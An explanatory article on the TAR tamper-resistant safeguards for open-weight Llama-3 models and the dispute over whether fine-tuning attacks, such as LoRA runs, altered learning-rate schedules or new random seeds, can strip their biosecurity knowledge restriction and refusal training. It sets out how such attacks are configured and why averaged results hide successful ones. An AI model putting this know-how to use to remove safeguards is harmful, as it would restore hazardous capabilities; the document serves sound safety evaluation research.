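# The TAR tamper-resistant checkpoints and the dispute over fine-tuning attack configurations

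## Open weights, fine-tuning attacks and the TAR release

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) is a training method for making the safeguards in an open-weight language model hard to remove. These safeguards are trained into the model itself, such as a habit of refusing dangerous requests or a gap in its knowledge of dangerous biology. A team led from Lapis Labs, the University of Illinois and the Center for AI Safety published the method in August 2024, along with code and trained models. Their paper, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), reported that the safeguards survived thousands of steps of hostile retraining. Four months later, Qi, Wei and colleagues at Princeton and Google attacked the released models. Their paper, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), reported that they could undo most of the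 protection, sometimes just by rerunning the TAR team's own attacks with a different random seed.

### Why open weights are a special case

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and what the model can do depends on them. The models at issue here have about eight billion. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others, like Meta with its Llama models, let people download them. Anyone with a downloaded copy can run it offline, share it, and change any of the weights.

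Mazeika (2024), one of TAR's developers, said in a talk also titled *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that open models spread the benefits of AI and reduce concentration of power, and that much of the research on making models robust would have been impossible without the Llama releases. Mazeika also warned that a model on the internet is available to everyone, including terrorist groups.

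A company that serves a model from its own machines can monitor customers' requests, block bad outputs with a second program, and cut off access. It can't do any of this to someone running a private copy. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) reviewed the alternatives in *Self-Destructing Models* and found that each could be circumvented. Users of the image generator Stable Diffusion could remove its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. Licences that forbid misuse restrain only people who respect them or who can be found and sued. Meta at first gave Llama only to applicants who agreed to its terms, but copies soon appeared on BitTorrent.

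That leaves safeguards inside the weights. The usual one is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model on examples of declined requests or rewards it for declining. But anyone who holds the weights can train the model to comply instead. Further training of a finished model is called fine-tuning, and fine-tuning to remove a safeguard is called a fine-tuning attack.

Such attacks need little data. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat on 1,000 harmful questions with compliant answers, then used a classifier to score the harmfulness of its replies from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.05 to 0.47 in their mildest attack and above 0.7 in the two stronger ones. Training the model beforehand to refuse another 10,000 unsafe questions did not help, and the same attacks still raised the average to about 0.75.

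Rosati and colleagues, drawing on earlier studies of models' internals, argue that refusal is shallow because safety training suppresses harmful abilities without erasing them, and because the mechanism that suppresses them sits in a small share of the weights. On this view, an attacker can restore those abilities with a small change to the weights, without teaching the model anything new.

### The parts of a fine-tuning run

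Much of the TAR dispute turns on training settings that sound too dull to matter, so it helps to know what they do.

Whoever runs the training chooses the data, normally text of the kind the model should learn to produce. The training program takes a few examples at a time, called a batch, and measures how badly the model predicts them. It then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce that error, and adjusts the weights slightly to match. Each such update is called a step.

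The learning rate controls the size of each update to the model's weights. If it is too small, the model barely learns, and if it is too large, the updates can destroy capabilities the model already had. The rate can change during the run according to a schedule. Many schedules begin with a warm-up, in which the rate rises from a very small value over the first steps, because the earliest updates are often the most erratic. Many also lower the rate towards the end. The optimizer is the rule for turning measured errors into updates, for instance by averaging over recent steps so that a single odd batch does not affect the model too much.

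Chance also affects training. Training programs usually shuffle the data, and a number called the random seed determines the order. If only the seed changes, the model sees the same examples in a different order and ends up with somewhat different weights, a difference people usually ignore.

Finally, the attacker chooses which weights to train. Full-parameter fine-tuning updates all of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices, which takes much less memory and is a common choice for people without expensive hardware.

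Together, these choices make up an attack configuration. People who fine-tune models for harmless purposes routinely vary all of them, and there is no reason to expect an attacker to be less flexible.

### Measuring what a model has been made to forget

The developers built two kinds of TAR safeguard, one for refusing harmful requests and one for restricting knowledge useful for weapons. The dispute is almost entirely about the second. To restrict knowledge, a developer needs a forget set, which contains the knowledge to suppress, and a retain set, on which the model should perform as well as before.

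The test of success is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge close to hazardous information, but not the hazardous information itself, on the theory that a model without the related knowledge will also lack the hazardous information. Each question has four options, so guessing yields 25%. The developers applied TAR to Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In their tests, the model gets 70.5% of the biosecurity questions right without TAR and 24.0% with it, before any attack.

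The main measure in what follows is post-attack accuracy, the WMDP score after a fine-tuning attack. The defender wants it near 25%. If it climbs back towards 70%, the suppressed knowledge has returned. A low score alone is not enough because, as Tamirisa and colleagues point out, a developer could get very high resistance by overwriting the weights with noise. They therefore also use MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, to check that the model is still useful.

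In computer security, a threat model is a statement of which attackers, with which means, a defense should withstand. Qi and colleagues use safe ratings as an example. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert using a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but the rating doesn't cover longer attacks. For TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues assumed an attacker with unrestricted access to the weights but limited computing power, and gave 1,000 to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning as an example of a reasonable limit.

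### Self-destructing models and RepNoise

The idea behind TAR came from Henderson and colleagues, then at Stanford, who first posted their paper in November 2022 and presented it at a conference in August 2023. They wanted a model so hard to adapt to a harmful task that an attacker might as well start from scratch. They defined the attacker's gain as the best score the attacker can reach on the harmful task starting from the released model, minus the best score the same attacker can reach starting from random weights, with the same data and budget for trying out settings. If the difference is zero or less, the released model gives the attacker no advantage in data.

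Notice the word "best" in that definition. It commits the defender to facing an attacker who shops around.

Their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the model's starting weights so that those attacks work poorly. They tested it on a very small language model and a collection of professional biographies, aiming to keep the model good at recognizing a person's profession but make it useless for recognizing gender. They replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their" to make the gender task less trivial. They then attacked the model with 50 fine-tuning trials, searching over learning rate, batch size, number of steps and which layers to freeze, and repeated the whole search six times with different seeds and subsets of data. The blocked model recognized gender about as well as one that started from random weights.

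Henderson and colleagues acknowledged that this was a toy problem and warned against over-confidence in the mechanism. But their attacker could search through settings and repeat the search with new seeds, the two kinds of variation that later caused problems for TAR. Peter Henderson, by then at Princeton, also co-authored the re-evaluation.

Rosati and colleagues introduced a different defense, Representation Noising (RepNoise), in May 2024. It trains the model so that its internal activations on harmful text move towards random noise, layer by layer, leaving an attacker less to recover. They counted a defense as viable if an attacker would need more training steps than the attacker could run. They also required it to work on harmful examples the defender had not trained on, and to keep the model useful and trainable for harmless tasks. In the Llama 2 experiments described above, RepNoise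 kept the harmfulness score between 0.08 and 0.13 after attacks with up to 10,000 examples. The attacks used three learning rates, and Rosati and colleagues acknowledged that higher rates could defeat the defense.

TAR applies the simulated-attack strategy to an eight-billion-parameter model and uses a different measure of what counts as a failed attack. Its developers considered RepNoise's robustness very limited and presented TAR as the first safeguard to withstand a wide variety of tampering.

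### Who wanted durable safeguards

Qi and colleagues list influence operations, cyberattacks and bioweapons development as the misuses that motivate research on tamper-resistant safeguards. If a safeguard could survive tampering by a hostile user, a developer could release a capable model's weights without enabling its most dangerous uses, and regulators could require such safeguards instead of banning open release.

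Tamirisa and colleagues also point to developers' own legal risk under tort law, which governs compensation for harm. Tort law requires a company to exercise reasonable care, meaning reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. If it is widely known that a few steps of fine-tuning strip a model's safeguards, then somebody doing so is foreseeable, and a developer who released the model anyway might be liable under existing law.

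Henderson and colleagues had made a related political argument. One proposal for the European Union's AI Act would have put liability on open-source models, and they expected regulators to use existing tools, such as access restrictions, if people regularly used open models to cause harm. Better technical protection would give regulators another option. By late 2024, according to Qi and colleagues, policy documents, including one from the US standards agency NIST, had begun to mention durable safeguards as a possible way to manage the risk.

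All of these motives depend on the safeguard working. A company that releases a model because it wrongly believes the dangerous knowledge is inaccessible may be worse off than one that never had the safeguard. Qi and colleagues gave this as their reason for focusing on evaluation, since a flawed test can create a false sense of security that may then influence decisions about policy and deployment.

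### What the developers released

The *Official Repository for "Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs"* (2024) contains code for the TAR training method, the rival defenses its developers compared it with, and the fine-tuning attacks from their paper. The developers also released models and datasets on Hugging Face. The saved models, or checkpoints, matter most for the later dispute. The developers recommend a machine with eight high-end A100 chips for training a model of this size with TAR, so outsiders can attack a finished checkpoint much more easily than they can make one.

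The dispute centers on two checkpoints, TAR-Bio-v1 and its replacement, TAR-Bio-v2, which both start from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and restrict biosecurity knowledge. Qi and colleagues tested only these two TAR checkpoints. They left out the refusal version because its developers had reported only a marginal effect for it.

The paper reports results in three knowledge domains, but the Princeton–Google re-evaluation covers only biosecurity, not chemical security or cybersecurity. The repository's training scripts cover biosecurity and cybersecurity. The hosting company Featherless, in its listing *lapisrocks/Llama-3-8B-Instruct-TAR-Cyber* (2025), dates the publication of a cybersecurity checkpoint to 15 February 2025. That would be two months too late for the re-evaluation, though a host's listing is weak evidence for a date.

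The sequence of events was short:

- **1 August 2024.** Tamirisa and colleagues posted the first version of their paper.
- **7 August 2024.** They released the code and the first models.
- **14 October 2024.** They released TAR-Bio-v2, having found contaminated data in the retain set behind the first checkpoint, and asked people to use the new one for evaluations.
- **10 December 2024.** Qi and colleagues posted *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. At the developers' request, they had used TAR-Bio-v2 as their default.
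- **10 February 2025.** The developers posted the fourth version of their paper. Its abstract has "hundreds" of fine-tuning steps where the August abstract had "thousands".
- **April 2025.** The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, included both papers, the one by Tamirisa and colleagues and the one by Qi and colleagues.

It is still unclear whether the successful attacks show that TAR does not make safeguards durable, or that it protects against some attacks but its developers never said precisely enough which ones.

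## How TAR trains a model to resist fine-tuning

During TAR training, the developers repeatedly attack their own model for a few dozen steps, measure how well the attack worked, and change the weights the model had before the attack so that the same attack would work less well. Mazeika, presenting the work of Tamirisa and colleagues in October 2024, described this as adversarial training in which the adversary can change the weights instead of the inputs. The finished model's resistance therefore depends a good deal on which attacks the developers used in training, and they had the resources to include only a few kinds.

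Before training against simulated fine-tuning attacks, the developers add an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't need to survive fine-tuning. For the models whose knowledge is restricted, they designed a safeguard called Random Mapping.

### Random Mapping

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer of the network adjusts these vectors in turn, and the last layer produces the model's prediction. The vectors are the model's internal representations, and Random Mapping scrambles them for text in the forget set.

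The developers assign each token a vector of random numbers. The assignment is fixed, so the same token always gets the same vector. They then train the model so that, on forget-set text, the representation of each token in every layer lines up with the random vector for that token. They measure this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The training minimizes

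(1 − |cosine similarity|), averaged over the forget set, + prediction error on the retain set

Because of the absolute value, a representation pointing directly opposite its target also counts as a success. The loss includes prediction error on the retain set to stop the model from scrambling its representations of all text.

If the mapping were perfect, the direction of each representation would depend only on the token itself. The model could still identify the individual words in a passage on cell biology, but would lose most of their combined meaning. RepNoise has no such fixed target for each token.

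Random Mapping works as long as nobody tampers with the model. In the 2024 version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues reported that a model with this safeguard alone scored 27.3% on WMDP-Bio, close to guessing. After fine-tuning attacks, its average score rose back to about 60%.

### A loop inside a loop

The second stage, tamper-resistance training, is where the rehearsals happen. It consists of 750 updates to the model, and each update goes like this:

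1. Pick one of the simulated attackers.
2. Run its attack for 64 steps, starting from the model's current weights.
3. At points along the way, measure how the attacked model does on forget-set text that the attacker did not train on, and calculate which changes to the weights would make it do worse.
4. Return to the weights from before the attack, and calculate which changes would keep the model good on the retain set.
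5. Combine the two calculations and update the pre-attack weights once.

The 64 attack steps form the inner loop and the 750 updates form the outer loop. Nothing the attacker learned carries over from one update to the next, since the developers discard the attacked weights each time. In symbols, they look for weights θ that minimize

λ_TR × average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and the average is over the simulated attackers. The tamper-resistance loss, L_TR, is low when the attacked model does badly on the forget set. The retain loss, L_retain, is low when the unattacked model still works well. The two λ's weight these losses, and for biosecurity the developers used 4 for tamper resistance and 1 for retention.

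The retain loss itself has two parts. One is the ordinary prediction error on retain-set text. The other is the squared distance between the model's internal representations of that text and those of a frozen reference copy, so that the model's workings stay close to the original as well as its answers. (In the paper's main equation, the reference is the model as it stood after Random Mapping. The pseudocode uses the original model instead.)

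The retain loss is computed only on the model before an attack, so the objective doesn't reward a model for staying useful afterwards. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that where TAR holds down accuracy on the forget set, the attacked model also does badly on the retain set. They regard this as the attacker's problem, but an honest user who fine-tunes the model on data that happens to contain forget-set material may also end up with a poor model.

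### The gradient shortcut

To improve the starting weights, the developers need to know how a small change to each weight would affect the outcome 64 attack steps later. Each step depends on a gradient (the list of how much the error changes as each weight changes), and that gradient depends on the weights produced by the previous step. Calculating the exact effect means tracing changes through all 64 steps, which takes too much computation to be practical for eight billion weights.

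The developers therefore approximate the gradient by writing the attacked weights as the original weights plus the change the attack made, and treating that change as a constant. Under this assumption, a small change to a starting weight changes the attacked weight by the same amount, so the developers can calculate the gradient at the attacked weights and apply it directly to the original ones. Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced this first-order approximation in 2017 for meta-learning, the study of training models so that they adapt well to later training. Meta-learning is normally used to find starting weights that lead to good performance after a few training steps, whereas TAR is used to find starting weights that lead to bad performance after many.

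A model with one weight illustrates what the shortcut does. Suppose the weight θ starts at 0, and the attacker wants to move it to 1 by minimizing the loss (θ − 1)²/2.

- **The attack.** The gradient of the attacker's loss is θ − 1, which is −1 at the start. With a step size of 0.5, one attack step moves the weight from 0 to 0.5.
- **The defender's gradient.** Let the defender's loss be the negative of the attacker's, −(θ − 1)²/2. At the attacked value of 0.5, its gradient is 0.5.
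- **The shortcut.** The defender uses that 0.5 as the gradient for the original weight. The exact gradient is half as large, 0.25, because with this step size a change of 1 in the starting weight changes the attacked weight by only 0.5.
- **The update.** With an outer step size of 0.1, the defender moves the starting weight from 0 to −0.05, away from the attacker's goal.

The same attack now moves the weight to 0.475 instead of 0.5 and leaves the attacker with a loss of 0.138 instead of 0.125. The exact gradient would have moved the starting weight to −0.025, so in this example the shortcut moves it in the right direction but by the wrong amount.

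The shortcut's error grows with the length of the attack. After two attack steps the weight is at 0.75, the shortcut's gradient is 0.25 and the exact one is 0.0625, a fourfold difference. Each further step doubles the ratio. In a real model the billions of weights also affect one another, so the shortcut can get the gradient's direction wrong as well as its size. The shortcut therefore has to be justified by how the trained model performs.

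The example also shows that distance alone is a weak defense. An attacker who starts from −0.05 and takes a second step reaches about 0.74, well past where the original one-step attack ended. To resist an attacker who can take hundreds of steps, the defender needs a starting point from which further steps don't help much.

The developers also save computation by running fewer attacks. The pseudocode calls for many separate attacks per update, which would be far too slow, so they run one 64-step attack and treat points along its path as attacks of different lengths. They use only some of these points, such as every fourth step, which would give 16 measurements per update. Over 750 updates, the attacks total 48,000 simulated steps. But the measurements within an update aren't independent, since they all come from one attack with one dataset and one learning rate.

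### Why the developers maximized uncertainty

In the one-weight example, the defender simply wants the attacker's loss to be high. Henderson and colleagues had built their earlier method on the same idea, but when Tamirisa and colleagues tried it on a large language model, it worked poorly.

The attacker's loss in an ordinary fine-tuning run is cross-entropy. For each token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0 when that probability is 1 and 0.69 when it is one half, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

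Because the attacker's loss has no upper limit, training a model to maximize it can diverge, with the loss growing out of control and the model becoming useless. The developers also found that the model learned to make the loss explode during the first few steps of the simulated attack but not at later steps, where it stayed low, so the defense didn't last through the attack. Capping the loss prevented the divergence, but the comparison in which the attacker recovered quickly already used a capped loss.

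They switched to entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over all the tokens that might come next, regardless of which one is correct. Entropy is highest when every token gets the same probability. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so its maximum entropy is ln(128,256), or about 11.76. The attacker's cross-entropy is then also about 11.76, because the correct token is no more likely than any other.

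The tamper-resistance loss for restricting knowledge is therefore negative entropy, measured after the simulated attack. Minimizing it makes the attacked model as uncertain as possible. With this loss, the developers could eventually keep uncertainty high at every step of the simulated attack, including the late ones. They describe the aim as keeping the attacker's loss flat at a high value, whereas the earlier approach mostly raised its starting point. In the talk, Mazeika said the outer loop was also more stable, and called it "crazy and surprising" that the method worked on large language models at all.

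Tamirisa and colleagues also adapted Henderson and colleagues' method to language models, with cross-entropy capped at the same 11.76. In the February 2025 version of the paper, the resulting model averaged 50.6% on WMDP-Bio after attacks, against 35.2% for TAR, and scored 49.1% on MMLU, against 54.7% for TAR. They similarly adapted SOPHON, a method that other researchers had designed for image models. That model scored lower than TAR on WMDP-Bio after attacks, at 28.3%, but it had lost nearly all its general knowledge, with an MMLU score of 27.2%.

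The loss depends on the kind of safeguard. For the version of TAR that protects refusals, the developers used direct preference optimization, which rewards the model for making a refusal more probable than a harmful answer to the same request. By the end of training, the model almost always preferred the refusal, even after a simulated attack. This gave little protection in the actual tests, which used different harmful data. After fine-tuning, jailbreak prompts still worked 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

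### The plateau

For biosecurity, the training carried over much better. Tamirisa and colleagues ran a 1,000-step attack with a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵. The attacker's loss stopped falling after about 200 steps and never went below 7. A loss of 7 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of roughly one in 1,100, so the attacked model was still close to useless on this material. When they ran the same attack on a model protected by LLMU, an existing method for removing knowledge, the loss took fewer than 20 steps to fall to a level that often indicates recovered knowledge.

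The attacked model's entropy stayed near its maximum for roughly the first 200 steps, a plateau about three times as long as any attack used in training. After that, the model became less uncertain but not much more accurate.

The developers trained versions of TAR against simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, then attacked each version for 1,000 steps. Longer simulated attacks tended to produce a higher plateau that lasted for more steps. This makes sense because training against an 8-step attack only requires the model to do badly for those 8 steps, and doesn't favor weights that still frustrate the attacker at step 50. Each additional simulated step adds another point at which the attacker's recovery raises the defender's loss.

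On this evidence, the developers would have liked to simulate even longer attacks, but they stopped at 64 steps because of the compute required. Any resistance to longer attacks is generalization, which they observed in experiments but which the training objective does not require.

A high attacker loss is also only a proxy for the defender's goal, which is low accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice questions. The developers note that WMDP accuracy often, but not always, recovers when the loss falls. The loss plateau is good evidence that an attack is failing to teach the model to predict forget-set text, but the multiple-choice score still has to be measured separately.

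### The six simulated attackers

For biosecurity, the developers rehearsed three kinds of attack, which differ in the training data:

- **Biology text from the Pile**, a large public collection of text. Another language model labelled passages as cellular biology or not, which yielded 7,558 passages for the forget set.
- **The Camel AI biology dataset**, which the developers packed into 54,258 samples of about 188 words each.
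- **Harmless text first, then biology text from the Pile.** The attacker trains on the retain set and switches partway through. The switching point is random, and on average falls about two-thirds of the way through the 64 steps.

Each kind of attacker had two versions, with learning rates of 2×10⁻⁵ and 4×10⁻⁵, making six in total. Their other settings were the same. All six used AdamW, a common optimizer, with batches of 64 examples and no warm-up. They trained all the weights instead of using LoRA.

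The six simulated attackers are a narrow set, differing only in their data and in their learning rate, which varies by a factor of two. If the training drew all six equally often, it used each about 125 times. The chemical security version had nine simulated attackers, some with a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁶, and the cybersecurity version had four. Those versions didn't vary the optimizer, batch size or schedule either. Outside attackers later changed the schedule, among other settings.

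The developers split each forget set 80–20, let the simulated attackers train on the larger part, and calculated the tamper-resistance loss on the rest. Otherwise the model might only have learned to do badly on the exact passages in the attacker's training data. Earlier work on first-order meta-learning had found that performance suffers without such a split.

The developers added the simulated attackers that begin with harmless text late in TAR's development, after attacks that mixed retain-set and forget-set training had broken intermediate versions. They then trained again. In the 2025 version of the paper, Tamirisa and colleagues report that the addition lowered average accuracy after these mixed attacks from 58.7% to 29.7%, and the average over all attacks from 44.9% to 35.2%.

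The developers present this as evidence that they can patch weaknesses one at a time, and the improvement is large. The earlier, unpatched version had already been trained against attacks on forget-set text, and its training included retain-set text throughout. Yet simply combining the two in one attack brought back most of the suppressed knowledge. The developers suggested that the same remedy could easily fix TAR's weakness to LoRA attacks, but they didn't try it.

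### What each part contributes

In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a method and measure how much worse it performs. Tamirisa and colleagues published ablations for the biosecurity model in 2024 and again in 2025. The numbers differ because the later tests used retrained models, shorter attacks and averages over three random seeds.

In the 2025 figures, a model with only Random Mapping averaged 61.6% on WMDP-Bio after attacks, and full TAR averaged 35.2%. Compared with the unprotected model's 70.5%, Random Mapping alone lowers the score by about 9 points. The simulated attacks in the second stage lower it by another 26, about three quarters of the total reduction.

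The 2024 figures show the same pattern. MMLU here leaves out the subjects related to the restricted knowledge.

| Model | MMLU | WMDP-Bio before attacks | WMDP-Bio after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Random Mapping only | 59.7% | 27.3% | 59.4% |
| Simulated attacks only | 62.5% | 47.3% | 46.9% |
| Both, without the representation part of the retain loss | 49.6% | 26.6% | 38.7% |
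| Full TAR | 54.9% | 24.0% | 31.3% |

Fine-tuning the model trained only on simulated attacks did not raise its accuracy on average, as one would want from a tamper-resistant model, but it already answered nearly half of the questions correctly before any attack. Random Mapping seems to produce the low starting score, and the simulated attacks then help keep it low. In the 2025 version, Tamirisa and colleagues say roughly the same about Random Mapping, that it keeps accuracy low before an attack. In 2024 they had called it important for tamper resistance itself.

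Removing the representation part of the retain loss lowered MMLU accuracy by about 5 points and also made the model less resistant to fine-tuning.

Raising the weight on the tamper-resistance loss, λ_TR, increased protection but reduced general ability. In the 2025 figures, raising it from 1 to 4 lowered post-attack accuracy by 4.7 points, from 39.9% to 35.2%, and MMLU by 7.8 points, from 62.5% to 54.7%. The 2024 figures had shown a better tradeoff, with post-attack accuracy falling by 9.5 points and MMLU by 7.6. The developers chose the higher weight for the biosecurity model both times.

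## The developers' own attack tests and the claim of August 2024

The developers designed and ran all the attacks behind the post-attack averages quoted so far. Based on these tests, Tamirisa and colleagues wrote in their August 2024 abstract that adversaries cannot remove TAR's safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". In the introduction, they reported that they had tested TAR against 28 adversaries and that it resisted attacks of up to 5,000 steps.

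Those 5,000 steps are the top of the developers' example range for an attacker's budget, 1,000 to 5,000 steps. The developers excluded attackers willing to spend a significant fraction of the model's original training cost, because they could simply train a model without safeguards.

### Twenty-eight attacks

For biosecurity, the 28 attacks used four kinds of data:

| Training data | Number of attacks | What varied |
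|---|---|---|
| Biology text from the Pile, part of TAR's own forget set | 20 | Optimizer, learning rate, schedule, batch size, full-parameter or LoRA |
| Hazardous biology text that TAR never trained on | 4 | Learning rate, number of steps |
| Retain-set text only | 2 | Learning rate |
| A mixture of retain-set and forget-set text | 2 | Learning rate |

These 28 attacks consist of 13 designs, each run at learning rates of 2×10⁻⁵ and 4×10⁻⁵, plus two runs at 2×10⁻⁶. The simulated attackers in TAR's training used the same two higher rates. One of the 13 designs matches a simulated attack except that it runs for 1,000 steps instead of 64.

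Other attacks differed more from the ones simulated in TAR's training. The developers tried four optimizers, while the simulated attacks used only one. Three attacks had a 30-step warm-up, two had a schedule that repeatedly lowers and resets the learning rate, and four had larger or smaller batches. The mixed attacks also reversed the order used in training, running 400 steps on forget-set text and then 600 on the retain set.

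The hardest test was probably fine-tuning on the unseen data. These nearly 600,000 short samples came from the WMDP benchmark's biosecurity forget set, so their content should be close to what the exam questions cover. Two of the attacks using this data ran for 5,000 steps, long enough to go through 320,000 samples, and the developers reported that TAR withstood both.

These two runs are the only evidence for resistance to "thousands" of steps, and both were in one of the three domains and used the same data and optimizer. The other 26 attacks all stopped at 1,000 steps. For chemical security and cybersecurity, the developers ran 24 attacks each, none longer than 1,000 steps. They left out the attacks on unseen data because they could not find a held-out dataset of similar quality.

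The developers had also worked against much of the list of test attacks before they reported TAR's results on it. Tamirisa and colleagues explain that they settled on many of the attacks during early experiments and added others when they found attacks that broke intermediate versions of TAR. Adding those attacks was good practice, but TAR's scores may still be better than it would get against an attacker with different ideas.

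### What the tests found

The natural comparison is RMU, an existing knowledge-removal method released with WMDP. All figures below are percentages. The MMLU scores again leave out related subjects, and guessing gives 25% on MMLU too.

| Domain | WMDP, no defense | WMDP, RMU after attacks | WMDP, TAR before attacks | WMDP, TAR after attacks | MMLU, no defense | MMLU, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
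| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 57.7 | 24.0 | 31.3 | 67.3 | 54.9 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 44.6 | 29.2 | 27.6 | 68.2 | 57.9 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 39.9 | 26.3 | 29.5 | 68.2 | 55.8 |

In biosecurity, the undefended model scored 45.5 points above guessing. After the attacks, the RMU model averaged 32.7 points above guessing, about 72% of the undefended model's margin. The TAR model averaged 6.3 points above guessing, or about 14% of that margin. The other three methods did about as badly as RMU, with average raw scores between 57.2% and 60.1%.

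The chemistry and cybersecurity results were similar. Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR resisted 23 of 24 attacks in chemical security and 21 of 24 in cybersecurity. However, there was less knowledge to protect in these areas. The undefended Llama model answers fewer than half of the questions correctly, so even a complete recovery raises the score by only about 20 points.

The protection lowered the biosecurity model's MMLU score by 12.4 points, or nearly 30% of the undefended model's margin over guessing. RMU lowered the score by 1.5 points. The developers called TAR's loss a "modest trade-off" and compared it to the accuracy that image classifiers lose when researchers train them to withstand adversarial inputs. A company deciding whether to release a TAR-protected model would find it hard to call a 12-point loss on a general knowledge exam modest.

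Tamirisa and colleagues also checked whether an honest user could still fine-tune the protected models. They trained the biosecurity model on economics texts for 800 steps. Its accuracy on economics questions rose from 56.7% to 64.2%, and its WMDP-Bio accuracy stayed at 24.0%. The cybersecurity model gained 5.4 points in economics and 1.2 on the restricted questions. These results are encouraging, but the training was gentle, with a learning rate one-tenth of the lower rate used in most of the attacks. The developers gave no economics score for the undefended model, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from new learning and how much from repairing damage that TAR had done.

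### The refusal version

TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning, jailbreak prompts still worked 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. (The paper's text gives TAR's figure as 61.7%.)

Before any tampering, jailbreaks worked on the TAR model 31.4% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the ordinary model. The TAR model also scored lower on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, with 6.3 out of ten compared with 8.1. Tamirisa and colleagues replied that resistance before tampering was not their priority, and suggested combining TAR with a stronger ordinary safeguard.

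The five attacks on refusals were also short. Each made ten passes through 541 conversations in which the assistant complies with harmful requests. That is about 170 steps at the usual batch size and about 340 in the one attack with smaller batches. The tests of this version therefore don't show what happens after thousands of steps.

### The LoRA attacks

Two of the 28 biosecurity attacks used LoRA, and both succeeded. Tamirisa and colleagues disclosed this, writing that TAR "is currently not robust" to attacks of this type. They took this as a sign that extensive testing is important when developing such defenses.

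The disclosure is clear but easy to miss, because it comes in the discussion of results, after the main tables. The abstract, introduction, conclusion and appendix on limitations don't mention it. The appendix does acknowledge that the tests covered no ways of changing the weights other than fine-tuning, that TAR would be expensive to apply to larger models, and that tamper resistance raises an attacker's initial costs but "can eventually be circumvented". In a short talk that October on the work of Tamirisa and colleagues, Mazeika acknowledged the loss on MMLU and mentioned "extensive red-teaming results", but not LoRA.

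Leaving this exception out of the headline claim was awkward because the developers had assumed an attacker with little computing power, and such attackers tend to use LoRA. Both LoRA attacks ran for 1,000 steps, the low end of the attacker's stated budget. Qi and colleagues, who later got similar results with LoRA, argue that the failure could count as a security failure if the attacker is allowed to use LoRA, and that the developers did not give it that emphasis in their claims. Whether or not the developers had fully specified the attacker, their August description did not exclude LoRA.

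### What an average hides

The main results table gives one post-attack number for each method in each domain, the mean over all the attacks. A simple illustration with invented scores shows how such a mean treats a rare success. Suppose that 26 attacks leave the model at 25%, no better than guessing, and that two LoRA attacks bring it to 65%:

(26 × 25% + 2 × 65%) / 28 = 27.9%

The reported figure would be less than three percentage points above guessing, although anyone who chose LoRA would recover most of the knowledge. If the developers instead averaged the full-parameter and LoRA attacks separately and weighted the two groups equally, the same scores would yield 45%. The worst case is 65%. All three figures describe the same safeguard and differ only in how much each attack counts.

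By the same arithmetic, the real biosecurity average of 31.3% rules out little. If no attack pushed the score much below 25%, the average is compatible with either about four of the 28 attacks restoring the model's accuracy completely or all 28 restoring a little of it.

Qi and colleagues objected to the averaging because 20 of the 28 attacks were variations on fine-tuning with the same Pile data and only two used LoRA, so the most effective attack got the least weight. They argued that an average should account for such clusters of similar attacks, and that a claim about security should emphasize the worst result anyway.

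Failed attacks also distort the average, because any damage they do to the model counts in the defense's favor. One rival safeguard, which the developers call Max Entropy, did not suppress chemistry knowledge. The model scored 50.0% with it and 47.8% without it. After the attacks, the safeguarded model's average score fell to 43.1%. The attacks had no suppression to undo, so on average they only made the model worse. A real attacker would delete a damaged copy and start again from the original weights.

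There is still a decent case for averaging. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that testing against a large set of attacks lets researchers measure incremental progress by the number and strength of the attacks a defense withstands. In 2024 every defense failed against at least one attack, so researchers who looked only at the worst case would have put TAR and RMU in the same category and missed a large difference between them.

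The worst case is also hard to compare across papers, because it can rise but never fall as the developer tries more attacks. A team that ran two attacks could report a better worst case than a team that ran 28, even if its safeguard were no stronger. Typical behavior matters, rather than the worst case, when the danger is that an ordinary user removes a safeguard by accident while fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues treat this as a separate, average-case problem.

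None of this helps much against someone who wants the dangerous knowledge. That person chooses the attack, can try as many as time and money allow, and needs only one to work. Nobody else sees the failed attempts, because the attacker runs them on a private copy of the weights. After a successful attack, the attacker can also share the resulting model so that others don't have to repeat it.

The developers' average supports the claim that TAR resisted most of the attacks they tried, and far more than earlier methods did. But in the August abstract they claimed that adversaries *cannot* remove the safeguards. That is a claim about the worst case, and the two LoRA results in the same paper contradict it.

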